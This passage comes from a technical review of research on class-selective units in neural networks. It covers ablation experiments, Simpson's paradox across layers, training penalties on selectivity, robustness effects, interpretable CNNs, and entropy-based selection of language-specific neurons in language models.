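Morcos and colleagues repeated the comparison with mutual information, which can be high for units that carry information about several classes. Mutual information also predicted damage poorly overall, although it seemed somewhat related to damage in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 network. The selectivity index's undervaluing of such units therefore does not fully explain its weak result.

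The two scores did diverge in CIFAR-10 networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread across a batch of inputs. These networks had lower selectivity but higher mutual information than networks trained without it, and they withstood cumulative ablation better. This combination can arise easily. With ten classes, a unit that is on for five has a much lower selectivity index than a unit that is on for one, but about twice the mutual information.

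Morcos and colleagues suggested from these findings that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying them might be a misleading way to understand it. The correlations are weak evidence of harm, because removing a harmful unit would improve the network, and a negative correlation requires only that removing selective units does less damage than removing others.

### Large losses in a few classes

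Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured the damage to each class separately. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. An average loss of 0.2 points over 365 classes adds up to 73 points, so these two classes account for about half the net loss. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the units in AlexNet's fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points.

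When accuracy is measured on many classes, the largest loss from removing a unit will usually be above zero by chance alone. Suppose that removing a unit makes an average of two images in each class newly wrong and two newly right. With 200 test images per class, as in Places, the worst-hit of 365 classes would typically lose about 3 points even though the unit has no class preference. Losses of 23 or 50 points are far too large to be explained this way, but a small maximum loss is only weak evidence that a unit has a preference.

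Zhou and colleagues also ran a control that deals with this problem. They randomly rotated the layer's activations, removed one direction of the rotated space at a time, and took the same maximum over classes. Removing actual units did more concentrated damage than removing random directions.

Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger accuracy drop in the worst-affected class but a smaller change in overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the worst-affected class from a unit's selectivity for each class, using units from three copies of AlexNet with different random starting weights. On units from two more copies, it predicted the right class 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for guessing at random among the 365 classes.

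They also removed groups of units, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had almost no effect. This shows that accuracy on a class can depend heavily on a small group of units. It doesn't test whether selective units matter more, because they chose units by how much each removal reduced accuracy, not by their selectivity scores.

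The findings of Zhou and colleagues are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. Selectivity is a poor guide to how much a unit matters for overall accuracy but a fairly good guide to which classes it matters for. A high selectivity score is therefore more useful for investigating how a network handles a particular class, such as bedrooms, than for deciding which units are expendable.

### Simpson's paradox

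In *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, a retitled version of their earlier paper, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) found a second reason for the weak correlations. They used cumulative ablation on small fully connected networks and averaged over 35 or 50 random starts for each setting. They scored units by mutual information, KL selectivity and the entropy of a unit's on/off state, which ignores the classes.

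They first ranked the units of both hidden layers together and removed those with the lowest scores. In MNIST networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, accuracy was 51.2 points lower after removing the 101 units with the lowest on/off entropy than after removing 101 at random. Removing the units with the lowest mutual information also reduced accuracy more than random removal did.

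This happened because nearly all the low-scoring units were in the first hidden layer. Each hidden layer had 100 units, so removing units in this order removed almost the whole first layer and left the second with almost no information about the picture.

Ranking units within each layer gave the opposite result. In the first layer of the same networks, removing the 80 units with the lowest mutual information left accuracy 21.9 points higher than random removal did, while removing the 80 with the highest left it 47.4 points lower. KL selectivity gave similar results in networks trained with a penalty on large weights on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Removing low-scoring units first left accuracy 15.2 points above random removal, and removing high-scoring units first left it 30.7 points below.

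Amjad and colleagues describe this as Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Six hypothetical units show how this can happen.

| Layer | Unit | Score | Accuracy lost if removed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.1 | 4 |
| 1 | b | 0.2 | 5 |
| 1 | c | 0.3 | 6 |
| 2 | d | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | e | 0.7 | 1 |
| 2 | f | 0.8 | 2 |

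Within each layer, a higher score always goes with a larger loss, so the rank correlation is 1. Across all six units it is −0.54, because most pairs contain one unit from each layer, and in every such pair the second-layer unit has the higher score and the smaller loss.

Two trends produce this pattern in real networks. First, scores tend to rise with depth. Early units detect general features such as edges, and later units combine them into more class-specific features. Morcos and colleagues also found that selectivity rose with depth on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

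The second trend is that later layers are often more redundant. In the MNIST networks trained with dropout, removing 80 random units lowered performance by 28.9 points more in the first layer than in the second. Removing the 50 lowest-scoring units of the second layer had a negligible effect, even though units there carried more class information than those in the first. Amjad and colleagues infer that many second-layer units carried the same information.

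A theoretical argument also supports this. A layer cannot carry more total information about the class than the previous layer, because that layer is its only input. So if individual units become more informative with depth, and the layers are equally wide, their information probably overlaps more.

The paradox is a serious problem for ranking layers by their average score. In the table, the second layer has a higher mean score than the first (0.7 against 0.2), but its individual units matter less: removing one loses an average of 1 point, against 5 in the first layer. This doesn't make the second layer less important as a whole. If no connections bypass a layer, removing all its units would make the network give the same answer to every input, and this applies to both layers. Amjad and colleagues advise against comparing these scores across layers.

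Their explanation probably doesn't account for all of Morcos and colleagues' results. It fits the MNIST network, which was also fully connected and used ReLU. But on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each layer, and it was still negative in the early layers, where Simpson's paradox would require it to be positive. Differences in architecture and training may explain the rest, since the CIFAR-10 network was convolutional and used batch normalisation.

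### Exceptions within layers

Batch normalisation is one of the exceptions Amjad and colleagues report. In MNIST networks trained with both batch normalisation and dropout, removing first-layer units with low KL selectivity left performance within 0.3 points of random removal. Removing 80 units with high KL selectivity lowered performance by only 13 points. They suspect that counting units as either on or off was too coarse for these networks.

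Results for sigmoid units were also weak and inconsistent. This may be partly because removed units were set to zero, a value that later layers had never received from them, since a sigmoid unit's output is always above zero. Fixing units at their means instead produced a smaller version of the ReLU result in one set of sigmoid networks. Removing 80 first-layer units with low mutual information left accuracy 10 points higher than random removal did, while removing 80 with high mutual information left it 11 points lower.

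In a very small FashionMNIST network, with 20 units per hidden layer and trained with dropout, the relationship reversed. Removing first-layer units with high KL selectivity did less damage than removing random units. Amjad and colleagues think that such a small layer needs units that distinguish several classes and has too few to dedicate any to a single class.

Dead units complicate even the positive results. In the third hidden layer of one CIFAR-10 network, about 70 of 250 units were active. Removing the active units destroyed the network's ability to classify, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. The scores separated the two groups perfectly, but any score that gives dead units zero would do the same. A fairer test of specificity would rank only the active units.

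The opposite error occurred in the second layer of another CIFAR-10 network. More than half of the layer's units had an on/off entropy of zero, so their mutual information and KL selectivity were also zero. Removing these units still reduced accuracy, which suggests that they were always on and that the strength of their responses carried information. They resemble the steady unit C, whose preference disappeared when only its on/off state was counted.

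### Redundancy and synergy

Even a perfectly estimated score for each unit cannot describe how units work together. Amjad and colleagues give three examples.

When one class, such as cats, is particularly easy to detect, every unit in a layer can have its largest KL divergence for that class. Ranking the units by KL selectivity then selects the best cat detectors. If an experimenter keeps only the highest-scoring units, the network may recognise cats and confuse everything else. Listing each unit's divergence for every class would let the experimenter choose a set of units that covers all the classes.

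In the second example, two units have identical activations. Both have high mutual information with the class, but they are redundant, since either could replace the other if the next layer's weights changed. The effect of removing one depends on the existing weights. Suppose each unit outputs 1 for cats and the next layer adds the two outputs. If the total must be at least 0.5 for the network to recognise a cat, removing one unit does no harm. If it must be at least 1.5, removing either unit makes the network miss every cat, even though the remaining unit carries the same information as the pair.

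In the third example, a network distinguishes two equally common classes. The correct answer is "cat" when exactly one of two units is on and "dog" when both or neither are. If each unit is on for half the images of each class, then each unit alone has zero mutual information with the class and a class entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. Together the units determine the class completely, which is called synergy. Both units look useless by any of the individual scores, but removing either one would reduce the network to guessing.

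In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) tested redundancy in larger networks. They removed 2,720 channels, one at a time, from three kinds of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They measured a channel's task information by how strongly its average activation correlated with the network's margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other. This measure differs from class entropy because a channel's activation could correlate with the margin for many classes.

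For each removal that noticeably increased the loss, they replaced the missing channel's activations with an estimate computed from eight other channels in the same layer. This lowered the loss in 84% of cases and reversed a median of 69% of the increase. Much of the information was therefore still in the layer, but in a form that the later layers could not use directly, as in the duplicate example with a threshold of 1.5.

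When the other channels could reconstruct a channel more accurately, they also tended to undo more of the damage from removing it. The rank correlation was 0.22 among channels with similar task information, while task information itself had almost exactly zero correlation with the amount of damage undone. The 0.22 correlation is modest, and Safaai and colleagues present their information scores as approximations. But their results support treating a unit's relation to the task and its replaceability as separate properties, and combining them into a single importance score loses information.

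### Newer tests with matched controls

Several recent experiments choose their controls from the same layer, which avoids the problem of comparing across layers. In *Uncovering Neural Learning Dynamics Through Latent Mutual Information* (*Entropy*, 2026), Issitt, Merino and colleagues trained VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on ten ImageNet classes. They calculated each channel's mutual information with the label and its share of the layer's total.

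Trained networks had more unequal shares than untrained ones, especially in deep layers. One measure, the normalised entropy of these shares over channels, not classes, fell only modestly with training.

They then removed the most informative channels until the removed channels accounted for 30%, 50% or 70% of a layer's total. This consistently reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random or least informative channels. Rescaling the remaining activations to restore the layer's original overall strength gave similar results, so a weaker signal alone did not explain the loss of accuracy.

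The within-layer relationship that Amjad and colleagues found in small networks also appears in larger convolutional ones, even ResNets, which use batch normalisation. Issitt and colleagues divided activations into 20 bins instead of two, but this may not explain why the relationship appears there, since Amjad and colleagues found that adding bins barely changed their own ablation results.

In a second test, they ranked VGG-16's channels by their information about one class. Removing the 6 to 8 channels that made up the top 5% of the total lowered accuracy on that class by 1.5 to 2 points, against 0.1 to 0.3 for random controls. Removing the top 30% lowered accuracy on the most affected classes by 7 to 19 points, against 0.5 to 1 for the controls. These results fit those of Zhou and colleagues, with the advantage that the channels were chosen by score before anyone measured the damage.

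Issitt and colleagues go further and conclude that a small subset of channels carries nearly all the information about the label. Their figures suggest less concentration than that. Reaching 10% of the total took 14 to 16 channels, about twice as many as reaching 5%, so even the highest-ranked channels had fairly similar shares. They also say that removing a class's channels leaves other classes unaffected, but by their description of the test, they evaluated only the target class.

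In a 2024 experiment, Lim and colleagues replaced the output of one of CLIP's later layers with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, which lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 68.25% to 64.82%. Switching off all 49,152 of the autoencoder's features lowered it to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing among a thousand classes. Accuracy fell steeply as they switched off more of the features that were most often active for each class, while switching off the same number of random features had little effect until the number became large.

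Random features are a weak control here. Only a few features of a sparse autoencoder are active for any one image, so most random choices are already at zero and removing them changes nothing. A more demanding control removed features that were often active across the whole dataset. Removing these also had much less effect than removing the features chosen for each class. The test supports the view that the network uses class-related features, but Lim and colleagues selected those features by how often they were active for a class, not by low label entropy, so a feature could be among the most active for dogs and for many other classes too.

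*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) comes closer to testing class entropy itself. It selected class-specific neurons in an audio model using a method that Tang and colleagues had introduced for languages, based on the entropy of activation frequencies. Switching off the 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz affected genre classification, while switching off random neurons did not. At least in this model, then, the neurons selected for low entropy played a role in classification.

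*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) has a good example of a control for depth. It removed 2,672 of the 36,864 feed-forward neurons in Pythia-160M, a small language model, choosing those with close counterparts in another model, GPT-2. As a control, it removed the same number of other neurons from each layer, using five different random selections. The matched neurons were disproportionately important for predicting text. They were not chosen by class scores, but the same control would suit an experiment on low-entropy units, which may also be concentrated at certain depths.

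### Reliance and understanding

A unit can be important to a network without being understandable to a person. In Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet experiments, the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights predicted both how much removing the unit affected overall accuracy and the largest accuracy loss in any single class. The sum is calculated without using the images that activate the unit, so it doesn't measure whether a person could describe what those images have in common.

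People can also understand units that seem unimportant when removed. If two units both detect cats and the network needs only one, removing either does no damage, but both are easy to describe. A unit can also be important without being class-specific. Amjad and colleagues cite work by Ukita in which removing early filters that respond to edges at particular angles did more harm than removing less selective filters. An edge at a given angle is easy to describe, although it appears in pictures of almost every class.

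Some evidence suggests that a network's reliance on single units and the ease of describing them can change together. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the channels of AlexNet's fifth layer, the largest drops in class accuracy from removing single units became much smaller, and far fewer units matched a concept in Network Dissection's list. Dropout may have caused both changes by spreading the information about each class over more units, so the result doesn't imply that a unit becomes easier to describe because the network relies on it.

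Ablation results for a unit also hold only within its own network. Issitt and colleagues moved the most informative channels from one network into another with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Accuracy fell every time, by about as much as when they moved random channels. A channel's usefulness depended on the surrounding layers, which had adapted to it during training.

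Removing units from a trained network cannot show whether the network had to develop class-specific units to learn the task. It might have learned equally well without them. Researchers can test this by penalising selectivity during training.

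## Training networks to be more or less class-specific

Ablation only tests networks that learned with the unit in place. To find out whether networks need class-specific units at all, an experimenter has to discourage such units during training.

### Penalising selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos did this in 2020 by adding the class selectivity index to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity index

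When α is negative, selective units raise the loss, so training makes units less selective. When α is positive, training makes them more selective, and when α is zero, training proceeds as usual. The index can be used in the loss because it changes smoothly with the network's weights. Top-image purity depends on a ranking of images, so training could not optimize it in the same way. The selectivity term covered every convolutional layer but not the output layer, and each setting had 20 networks with different random starts.

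The experiments used three convolutional networks. ResNet18 was trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 were trained on CIFAR-10. The table's third column converts the index into a ratio, (1 + index)/(1 − index), which is a unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, divided by its average over the other classes.

| Network and penalty | Mean selectivity index | Favourite class relative to the others | Test accuracy |
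|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, no penalty | 0.35 | 2.1 | 51.6% |
| ResNet18, α = −1 | 0.22 | 1.6 | 53.6% |
| ResNet18, α = −3 | 0.12 | 1.3 | about the same as with no penalty |
| ResNet20, no penalty | 0.22 | 1.6 | baseline |
| ResNet20, index cut by a factor of 2.5 | 0.09 | 1.2 | no detectable change |
| ResNet20, index cut by a factor of 20 | 0.01 | 1.02 | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16, no penalty | 0.35 | 2.1 | baseline |
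| VGG16, index cut by a factor of 5 | 0.07 | 1.15 | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16, index cut by a factor of 10 | 0.03 | 1.06 | about 1 point lower |

Reducing selectivity raised ResNet18's accuracy by 2 points. Its accuracy fell below that of the ordinary network only under very strong penalties, which took the selectivity index below about 0.1. ResNet20 lost about 2 points when its typical unit responded only 2% more strongly to its top class than to the rest. These networks did not need strongly class-specific units to classify images well. Even without a penalty, their units were only mildly selective on average.

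Leavitt and Morcos also write that ResNet20 learns more than three times as much selectivity as it needs for its best accuracy. That figure is slightly too high because it comes from the first setting where accuracy fell detectably, so the factor of 2.5 is safer.

The result probably holds for class entropy too, at least on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, a unit with an index of 0.09 can have at most 11.7% of its activity in any one class. It must spread its activity over nearly all of them, so its normalised class entropy cannot be much below 0.95.

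Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks. ResNet18's accuracy fell detectably at the smallest positive α tested and was about 25% at α = 5. Networks trained to be less selective (α = −2) were 6 percentage points more accurate than those trained to be more selective (α = 2).

Side effects could have caused part of this harm. In ResNet20, rewarding selectivity produced many dead units, which reduce the network's capacity. Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with leaky ReLU, an activation function that keeps a small slope below zero so that units can recover. This produced no dead units, but accuracy still collapsed. They also checked whether units had a high selectivity index because they responded to almost no images. At α = 0.7, where ResNet20 had already lost 5 points of accuracy, most units still responded to over 80% of images.

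The effects also depended on depth. Penalising selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and barely lowered ResNet20's. Penalising it in the last three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point at best and lowered ResNet20's. Early layers therefore seem to need class-specific units less than late ones, although rewarding selectivity in the late layers also lowered accuracy.

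The experiment undermines the use of average selectivity as a sign of a better model, because the more accurate ResNet18 had the lower average. None of this measures whether people can understand the units.

### Where the selectivity went

A network could satisfy the penalty while keeping its class-specific signals. Suppose one unit detects cats and another detects dogs. The network could replace them with one unit that computes their sum and another that computes their difference (plus a constant to keep it positive). Neither new unit would be specific to one class, but a later layer could recover both original signals by adding and subtracting. The selectivity would then be in weighted combinations of units, which are other directions in activation space.

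Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. The first used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two layers by finding the combinations of units that correlate most strongly between them. Rotating a layer's activations does not change the result. If the penalty had only rotated the activations, a penalised network should be about as similar to an ordinary network as to another penalised one. It was less similar to the ordinary network at every penalty strength in ResNet20, and at all but the weakest in ResNet18. The penalty had therefore done more than rotate the activations, but this test can't show whether it had removed selectivity.

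The second check searched for selectivity directly, using an optimisation procedure to find the set of perpendicular directions in each layer with the highest average selectivity index. The procedure used one set of images to find the directions and another to score them. If selectivity had only moved from individual neurons to combinations of neurons, this maximum should have stayed the same. It fell as the penalty grew stronger, so most layers had lost some selectivity in every direction that the procedure could find.

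In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum barely changed. This is unsurprising, because the output layer must compute a separate score for each class from weighted combinations of the final layer's units. A network that classifies well therefore needs class-specific directions there, even if its individual units are not class-specific. Leavitt and Morcos's conclusion that the penalty lowers selectivity across all directions is too strong for these layers.

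Leavitt and Morcos found that the penalty consistently lowered both the index and top-image purity. They measured purity using as many top images as there were test images per class (1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for Tiny ImageNet). Adding a constant to every unit's activations would also satisfy the penalty, but it would lower the index without lowering purity, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

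### Corrupted and adversarial images

*On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* tested the same kinds of penalised networks on altered images rather than clean photographs. It found that lower selectivity made networks more robust to one kind of alteration and less robust to another.

The first kind was ordinary corruption, such as noise and blur. Reducing selectivity raised ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images by up to 4 points. Some of this gain could reflect better accuracy on clean images, so the paper also divided accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. By that measure, lower selectivity still helped with 12 of 15 types of corruption on Tiny ImageNet and 15 of 19 on CIFAR-10.

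The second kind was adversarial, where an attacker who knows the network's weights calculates which tiny changes to the pixels will raise its loss most. Networks with lower selectivity did worse against two standard attacks. Their outputs were also more sensitive to small changes in the input, which these attacks exploit.

The paper links this to dimensionality, the number of independent directions needed to account for 90% of the variation in a layer's activations. Less selective networks had higher-dimensional activations in their early layers, and adversarial changes spread over more dimensions than ordinary corruption did. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, report the same two opposite effects and suggest that less selective networks give an attacker more to exploit because more of their units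 take part consistently. This is plausible, but the penalty changed selectivity, dimensionality and sensitivity together, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of dimensionality.

Class selectivity is therefore unnecessary for accuracy on clean inputs, but it can help a network resist deliberate attacks. Reducing selectivity in ResNet18 can improve its clean accuracy, but it also removes some of that resistance.

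### The first epoch of training

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why ordinary training produces selectivity if finished networks can do without most of it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, they measured the selectivity index of ResNet-50, a larger network, after every epoch (one pass through the training images) as it learned the full thousand classes of ImageNet.

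Selectivity rose sharply in all parts of the network during the first epoch, mostly within the first 2,000 batches of images. It then stayed high in the last group of layers, but fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers and settled at a lower level.

They then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers only, using α = −20, and varied when the penalty began. Networks penalised from the start learned much less well. Those penalised only after one to five epochs did almost as well as networks with no penalty, so the harm came from suppressing selectivity in the first epoch. ResNet18 and ResNet34 also did worse when the penalty applied from the start than when it began later.

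The timing of the penalty seems to matter, not just its size relative to the classification loss. Guessing among a thousand classes gives a classification loss of 6.9, and with an average index of 0.3 the penalty would add 6. After five epochs the classification loss is lower, so the same penalty weighs relatively more, yet it did little harm then.

These results are compatible with those of Leavitt and Morcos, who mostly used much weaker penalties from the start of training. Ranadive and colleagues also found little difference from ordinary training with α = −1. A network can apparently train well with somewhat less early selectivity, but not with almost none.

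They describe the first epoch as a critical period, but another of their experiments suggests that losing the early burst of selectivity delayed learning without doing permanent damage. When they applied the penalty for only the first four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20, but it never caught up if the penalty stayed on. The network may have recovered because the burst could happen later instead.

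To explain this, they propose that the network behaves almost like a single linear layer at first. Early and late layers had very similar activations in the first few epochs, so late layers might rely on crude class detectors in early layers until better features develop. Ablation gave this some support. Removing the most selective channels of the early and middle layers did more damage in the early epochs than later, though the trend was unclear in one of the three groups of layers. Even in the early epochs, however, removing random channels did more damage than removing the most selective ones.

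Rewarding selectivity in the first four epochs, or in the first epoch alone, also lowered accuracy, so the natural burst was not too small.

In a finished network, some of the selectivity in the early and middle layers may be left over from the start of training, so a high score there need not reflect anything the network still depends on. In the last layers, however, selectivity stayed high, and removing selective channels did more damage than removing random ones at every stage of training.

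### Filters trained to respond to one category

Other researchers have trained networks to be more class-specific so that they would be easier to understand. The best-known example is *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, which aims to make each filter in the top convolutional layers respond to one part of one kind of animal, such as a cat's head.

The method compares a filter's feature map with one template for each position in the map, which is highest at that position and decreases around it. Another template is negative everywhere and represents an image without the part the filter detects. During training, the method assigns each filter the category that activates it most. The filter's loss is lower when its map matches a single position template for images of that category and the negative template for all other images.

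The loss is the negative mutual information between feature maps and templates. It is the sum of a constant and two entropies. The first entropy measures uncertainty about whether a map comes from the filter's own category or another, and the second measures uncertainty about where the part is in the image. The first has only two outcomes, whereas class entropy is calculated over all the classes, but minimizing either one favors filters that are active for one category and inactive for the rest.

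The networks also have a mask that removes activity far from the strongest point of each feature map. The mask alone makes activity more concentrated, so it is harder to tell what the filter loss achieves.

Two tests compared filters with annotations of animal parts, which were not used in training. The first measured how often a filter's active region overlapped a labelled part such as the head or torso. For networks that recognised one category at a time, the average rose from 0.50 to 0.77 in VGG-16 and from 0.35 to 0.65 in AlexNet. The second measured how much the distance between the filter's strongest point and a landmark, such as the animal's head, varied between images. This variation should be small if the filter always responds to the same part. On 30 kinds of animal, the variation fell from 0.144 to 0.085 in VGG-16.

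*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) added the control missing from these results, a network with the mask but without the filter loss. The table gives the variation in distance for six kinds of animal, where lower is better.

| Network | Original | With an extra ordinary layer | Mask without filter loss | Mask and filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
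| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |

Nearly all the improvement came without the filter loss. In a lower layer of VGG-16, however, the loss reduced variation from 0.134 with the mask alone to 0.126 with both, compared with 0.139 in the original network. The overlap test did not include the mask without the loss as a control, and it used feature maps from which the mask had already removed stray activity. It is therefore unclear how much of the large improvement on that test is due to the loss.

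Zhang and colleagues also report "semantic purity", which rose from 0.37 to 0.57 in VGG-16 when they added the filter loss to a network with the mask. This score is the share of a filter's activity that falls close to its strongest point. It does not depend on classes, so a filter could score 1 while responding to every animal. The loss rewards nearly the same thing, since its templates also define the region that counts as "close". The increase therefore shows that training worked as intended, but it is not independent evidence of interpretability.

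The closest thing to a test of class purity compares each filter's activation on its target category with its activation on the others. In one version of VGG-16 trained with the filter loss, the average activation on the target category was 11.6 times the average on the others, compared with 3.1 times without the loss. The filters became more class-specific, but the loss also directly trains them to be. No experiment used the category term without the location term, so whether low entropy between categories helps on its own was not tested.

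The effect on accuracy was mixed. Networks that recognised a single category became slightly worse, with VGG-16 falling from 98.7% to 95.4% on one dataset. Networks that distinguished six categories improved, by 6 points in VGG-M and 2 in VGG-16. This improvement seems to conflict with the harm that Leavitt and Morcos found from rewarding selectivity, but these experiments involved only the top layers and very few classes. The interpretable networks also had one more convolutional layer than the originals, so the filter loss may not have caused the improvement.

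Leavitt and Morcos also found that more selective networks were harder to fool with adversarial attacks. But Zhang and colleagues' interpretable VGG-M was easier to fool than the original, needing an average distortion of 0.0024 rather than 0.0030. They think this is because its filters ignore texture. The difference was small compared with the variation between images, and it almost disappeared in VGG-16.

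### Lower entropy as a by-product

The loss for interpretable CNNs includes an entropy between categories. In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) obtained lower label entropy without optimizing for it. They aimed to predict when CLIP would misclassify an image, and whether the cause was an ordinary mistake, a corrupted picture or an adversarial attack.

A sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features was trained on CLIP's activations in three stages. First, the autoencoder learned only to reconstruct the activations. It was then kept fixed while a second network, the predictor, learned to recognise failures from its features. Finally, both networks trained together, so that the features could change in ways that helped to predict failures.

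After the last stage, the labels of the ten images that activated each feature most strongly had an average entropy of 1.955, compared with 2.598 for a standard autoencoder. These figures must be in bits, because the entropy of ten images can be at most 2.30 in natural logarithms. They are equivalent to about 4 effective classes, compared with about 6 for the standard autoencoder.

Failure prediction also improved. The next table gives the area under the ROC curve as a percentage. This is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen correct classification above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 50.

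| Input to the predictor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's activations, no autoencoder | 77.6 | 68.2 | 64.6 |
| Autoencoder without the final stage | 82.1 | 73.4 | 70.2 |
| Autoencoder with all three stages | 93.9 | 85.6 | 81.4 |

The full method also outperformed the best of four earlier methods, which scored 91.7, 80.6 and 77.6. But it made the autoencoder slightly less accurate, raising the reconstruction error from 0.0015 to 0.0019.

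The final stage lowered entropy and improved predictions, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. Ma and colleagues say only that class-specific features may be more informative about failures. The same stage also gave the predictor more training on new examples and could have changed the features in other useful ways.

Some indirect evidence supports their suggestion. Of the 1,000 features most often active on correctly classified images, 703 were class-specific by their label entropy, compared with 586 on ordinary mistakes. A lack of class-specific activity could therefore indicate that an image has been misclassified. But class-specific features also indicate what kind of object is in the picture, and CLIP is bound to misclassify some kinds more often than others. The predictor might have learned which classes are difficult without learning how CLIP fails on a particular image.

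To separate these explanations, researchers could lower label entropy directly, without failure labels, and then train the same predictor on the resulting features. They could also repeat the final stage while holding label entropy at its original level. If prediction still improved just as much, lower entropy would not be the reason.

Training also made the rarer features even rarer, which can lower their label entropy by chance. Shuffling the labels for each autoencoder would show how much of the fall in entropy is due to this.

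Ma and colleagues added a human check, judging whether the reference images for each of the most strongly activated 1% of features shared a concept consistent with a class. The images did so for 44% of these features in the failure-trained autoencoder and 24% in the standard one. This confirms that the labels were not misleading, but the check measures nearly the same thing as label entropy, using the same ten images for each feature.

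### When the score is the target

A score that is informative about ordinary networks can stop being informative once networks are trained to optimise it. Suppose that, in ordinary networks, most units with low class entropy are also easy to describe. Low entropy is then a useful sign that a unit is easy to describe, even though entropy measures something else. Training for low entropy favours any change that lowers it, including changes that make no unit easier to describe. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target.

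A trivial way to improve the scores is to lower a unit's bias slightly. This can remove faint background activity, and with it most of the entropy computed from activation frequencies, while the unit detects almost exactly what it did before. A less trivial way is to classify inputs earlier in the network. Every unit in a layer could then detect a single class and score perfectly, but the computation that recognises the class would have moved into the layers below, where it would be no easier to follow.

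Leavitt and Morcos found that the selectivity index and top-image purity rose and fell together in most settings. But when they rewarded the index strongly in ResNet20, the relationship became inconsistent. They suggest that some units' index rose because they responded to very few images, which does not raise purity.

An independent test therefore needs a score that training did not optimise, either directly or through an equivalent measure. Purity in the class distribution is not an independent test for a network trained on the selectivity index, because the two rank units in the same order. Top-image purity is better, but it still rewards concentration on a class. Jacquier and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with extra terms that encourage sparsity, then evaluated them using purity and a score based on how similar a feature's activating images are. Training targeted neither score,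 but sparser features can gain purity by chance, so a shuffled baseline would still help.

Ablation can test whether a network with better entropy or purity scores also has features that matter for particular classes. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) trains a simple classifier on an autoencoder's features, sets the features with the largest weights for a class to zero, and measures how far accuracy on that class falls. This test would not show that people can describe those features.

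Before a score could again count as evidence that units can be described, some people would have to describe units from some of the images that activate them, and others would have to use those descriptions to predict the units' responses to new images. The new images should include some that activate the units weakly or moderately, since training may have made only the strongest responses more class-specific. The comparison network should have the same architecture, similar accuracy and similarly active units, and differ only in lacking the entropy term. For interpretable CNNs, both networks should keep the mask and the extra layer, and the comparison network should lack only the part of the filter loss that favours a single category.

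## Entropy over languages in language models

Researchers use class entropy to look for language-specific neurons in multilingual language models. Languages are convenient classes because labelled text is plentiful and the sampling errors that affect scores over a thousand image classes are small here. Tang and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 as language activation probability entropy (LAPE). Later studies have mostly kept its formula and changed the text, the thresholds or the kind of unit.

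### How LAPE selects neurons

LAPE scores neurons in a model's feed-forward layers. In models such as LLaMA-2, each of these neurons computes a gate value and multiplies it by a second number before passing the product on. LAPE looks only at the gate, and counts the neuron as active on a token when the gate is above zero. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language through the model, and calculate each neuron's class entropy from its activation frequencies.
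2. Find the 95th percentile of all the activation frequencies in the model, and discard every neuron that stays below it in all languages.
3. Keep the neurons with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of the model's total.
4. Assign each of these neurons to every language in which its frequency exceeds the threshold from step 2.

The paper describes the second and third steps in the opposite order, but its totals fit the order given here. In LLaMA-2 70B, LAPE selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons, which is 1%, and filtering afterwards would have left fewer.

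Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens, 30% of Spanish tokens and 2% of tokens in each of five other languages. Its entropy is 1.53 bits, out of a maximum of 2.81. With the LLaMA-2 70B threshold of 0.515, LAPE would assign it to French alone, despite its activity on Spanish. The label "French neuron" therefore depends on the threshold as well as the entropy.

### Switching the neurons off

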